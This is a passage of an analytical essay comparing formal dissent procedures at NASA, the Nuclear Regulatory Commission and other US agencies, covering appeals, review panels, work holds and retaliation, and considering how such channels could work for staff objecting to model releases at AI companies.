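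In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's left wing soon after launch. Engineers tried several times to get images of the wing in orbit, but shuttle managers did not pursue their requests. The damage let hot gas into the wing when the shuttle returned 16 days after launch, and all seven crew members died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had faced a reversed burden of proof. They had to show that the shuttle was unsafe before managers would get the images they needed as evidence.

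A dissent channel that only recorded these engineers' concern would have been of limited use to them, because they needed someone with authority to order the images. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. This authority would have its own funding and no responsibility for schedule or cost.

### NASA's technical authority and formal dissent

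NASA now has three technical authorities, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains that they report to the agency's head, the administrator, through a separate line from the programme managers. A technical authority's direction about one of its own requirements binds the programme, even if the manager disagrees. The manager can then ask for review at a higher level, according to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*.

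Anyone on a NASA team can use the Formal Dissent process, which the agency called "Dissenting Opinion" until 2020. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone thinks is not in NASA's best interests and that is important enough for timely review by higher management. The two sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on, then each side's position, reasons and recommendation. If the matter is urgent, they can present their cases orally instead. The relevant manager then decides.

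At NASA, a dissenter who loses can appeal through successive levels of management to the administrator. NASA usually puts the disputed decision on hold, but a manager can go ahead by accepting responsibility for the risk. This exception prevents a minor complaint from stopping a mission and makes the manager answerable if the dissenter was right. NASA prohibits retaliation, though POGO found no specific penalties in the policy.

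NASA has no central record of dissents, so there is little evidence of how much people use the process. Nigel Packham, a safety manager at its Johnson Space Center, told POGO that at least two dissents had reached the administrator. He had earlier described helping with two cases that took between four and seven months. These cases show that people use the appeal route, but POGO doesn't report how any of them ended, so they don't show that it improves decisions.

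NASA also has an anonymous system for reporting safety concerns, which it created in 1987 after the Challenger accident. Employees and contractors mail a report to an outside contractor, which removes identifying details before passing it to safety officials. People had used the system at least 808 times by 2020, about 25 times a year. NASA closes a case only after finishing any corrective action, which usually takes 9 to 18 months for concerns that aren't critical. Critical concerns are supposed to receive daily attention.

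### The nuclear regulator's two procedures

The NRC created its Differing Professional Opinion process in 1980, a year after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Any employee or contractor can use it to dispute a final decision on a technical, legal or policy issue. They must first try to settle the matter informally or explain why they haven't. They can remain anonymous by having a colleague act as a go-between.

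A programme manager accepts the submission and sets up a panel of at least three people with relevant expertise. Where feasible, the panelists come from outside the chains of command involved, and one should come from a list that the dissenter proposes. The panel and the parties agree on a summary of the dispute, so that nobody can later substitute an easier question. The panelists then read internal documents, interview staff and write a report for a senior manager, who makes the decision. Employees, but not contractors who work at power plants, can appeal to the NRC's executive director for operations, whose ruling is final. The dissenter can also ask the agency to publish the case file.

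In 2006, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission added the Non-Concurrence Process, which lets staff object to a decision they are working on before it is final. Staff used this process almost 15 times a year from 2010 to 2018, compared with slightly more than three times a year for Differing Professional Opinions. The Non-Concurrence Process is simpler, and people may find it easier to change a draft than to make a manager reverse a published decision.

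In 2019, an employee's dissent about reactor fuel led the NRC to clarify its policies and processes. The agency had initially rejected the dissent and changed course only after he appealed. POGO says that such changes are not uncommon but doesn't give the share of dissents that the NRC upheld, so the case shows that the process can change a decision but not how often it does. That share would also need careful interpretation, because an agency that upheld every objection might be making many bad decisions in the first place.

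The process is slow. Most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, although the target was 120. A 2018 review recommended 20 changes, including letting managers use a smaller panel, or none, when they think a fuller review is unnecessary. This could save months on a simple case, but it would also let a manager avoid independent review of an inconvenient one.

Staff who use the procedures often think that doing so harms them at work. In a 2016 survey, every respondent who had submitted a Differing Professional Opinion reported negative consequences, such as exclusion from meetings or lost career opportunities. In a 2013 survey, 75% of respondents who had used the Non-Concurrence Process said it had led to a worse performance rating. These surveys covered few people and recorded perceptions, not proven retaliation. But in an agency-wide survey in 2015, 20% of respondents did not believe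 they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation, so the worry was not limited to staff whose dissent had been rejected.

Lawrence Criscione, an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), believed that the agency was ignoring the danger to a reactor downstream of a large dam. In 2012, he sent an unclassified report to congressional offices and copied his superiors. They asked the NRC's inspector general to investigate him, and the inspector general referred him to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. The prosecutor declined to bring a case, and Criscione kept his job. His colleagues could still reasonably conclude that the inspector general's office, which was meant to protect dissenters, might act against them.

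### Features of channels that change decisions

| Channel | Time allowed | Who examines the dissent | Appeal | Does the decision wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department (1998 rules) | Normally 30 to 60 working days | Policy planning staff | None in the rules | No |
| NASA Formal Dissent | No fixed limit | Managers at successive levels | Up to the administrator | Usually, unless a manager accepts the risk |
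| NRC Differing Professional Opinion | 120-day target, often missed | A panel of at least three | Employees can appeal to the executive director | The dissenter disputes a decision already made |

A deadline for answering dissent helps only if it falls before the decision takes effect and the person answering has to address the objection. The State Department promised answers faster than the NRC usually gave them, but its replies often just restated existing policy. The NRC's agreed summary of the dispute makes it easier to ensure that the answer addresses the objection, because the dissenter can check the answer against the summary.

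An independent reviewer matters most when the people who made the decision have an interest in defending it. The NRC's panels have some independence, but the agency's own managers still decide. The Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, goes further by requiring a decision-maker to get a senior official's approval before departing from the panel's recommendation. This leaves the decision with one person but makes it harder to ignore the experts. However, the department's panel can consist of a single person, which loses much of the benefit of a panel.

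The 2019 fuel case is the clearest evidence for a right of appeal, because the first response went against the dissenter. The possibility of an appeal gives the person writing that response a reason to take care, even if most dissenters never appeal. Appeals work better if the person hearing them had no part in the original decision. NASA's appeals go to higher managers, who may share the first manager's worries about the schedule, but the separate technical authorities give a dissenter another senior person who might take up the case.

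The power to stop work would have mattered most to the shuttle engineers. NASA now has a temporary hold that managers can override, and its safety staff have separate powers to suspend work, according to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007). The hold reverses the burden the Columbia engineers faced, because the manager has to act for work to continue. NASA lets managers override the hold because it can also cause delay.

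These comparisons can't establish how much any one feature contributes. Engineers can often settle a dispute about an O-ring with a test, whereas diplomats may disagree about a war because they want different things. The State Department's channel might change few decisions even with a panel and an appeal, because a president can reject expert advice for political reasons. A good procedure may also go unused. The Food and Drug Administration's drug evaluation centre offers review by a panel, but it received two submissions in nine years and rejected both before a panel saw them. Its staff may settle disagreements informally, or they may have given up on raising them.

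### What is different at an AI company

At the pace of OpenAI's Astra releases in autumn 2026, a nuclear-style review of 200 to 300 days would span about three or four releases. NASA's option of an oral hearing and the NRC's practice of letting staff object to a draft fit a release schedule better. A company could use a fast process for objections to a particular release and a slower panel, working between releases, for disputes about its methods.

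AI companies can also keep dissent secret more easily than government can, though government is hardly open. McCaul recounted that the House Foreign Affairs Committee first asked for the Kabul cable in August 2021 and subpoenaed it in March 2023. The State Department later let the committee's two leaders read it. Congress could at least rely on its established role in overseeing the department. Freedom of information law also eventually opens many government records, but it doesn't give the public a right to see a private company's dissent files. A company could adopt the NRC's practice of letting dissenters request publication, while removing trade secrets and instructions for misuse.

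Diplomats worry about promotion, since the foreign service dismisses officers who are not promoted in time. AI researchers may also own shares worth far more than their salaries. An objection that delays a profitable launch could reduce the objector's wealth and that of every colleague they must keep working with. Wealth can also make a researcher freer to speak, because losing the job matters less. Either way, the person who judges the objection should not gain from the launch. Anthropic could extend its ban on financial interests among outside reviewers to whoever hears an appeal.

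Finally, the NRC is a regulator. Its engineers argue about the safety of reactors it does not own, and it earns nothing from the electricity they produce. An AI company judges its own product, and no US regulator has to approve the release. A tester who fails to persuade the chief executive or the board can warn the authorities, but the company can release the model before they finish reviewing her report.
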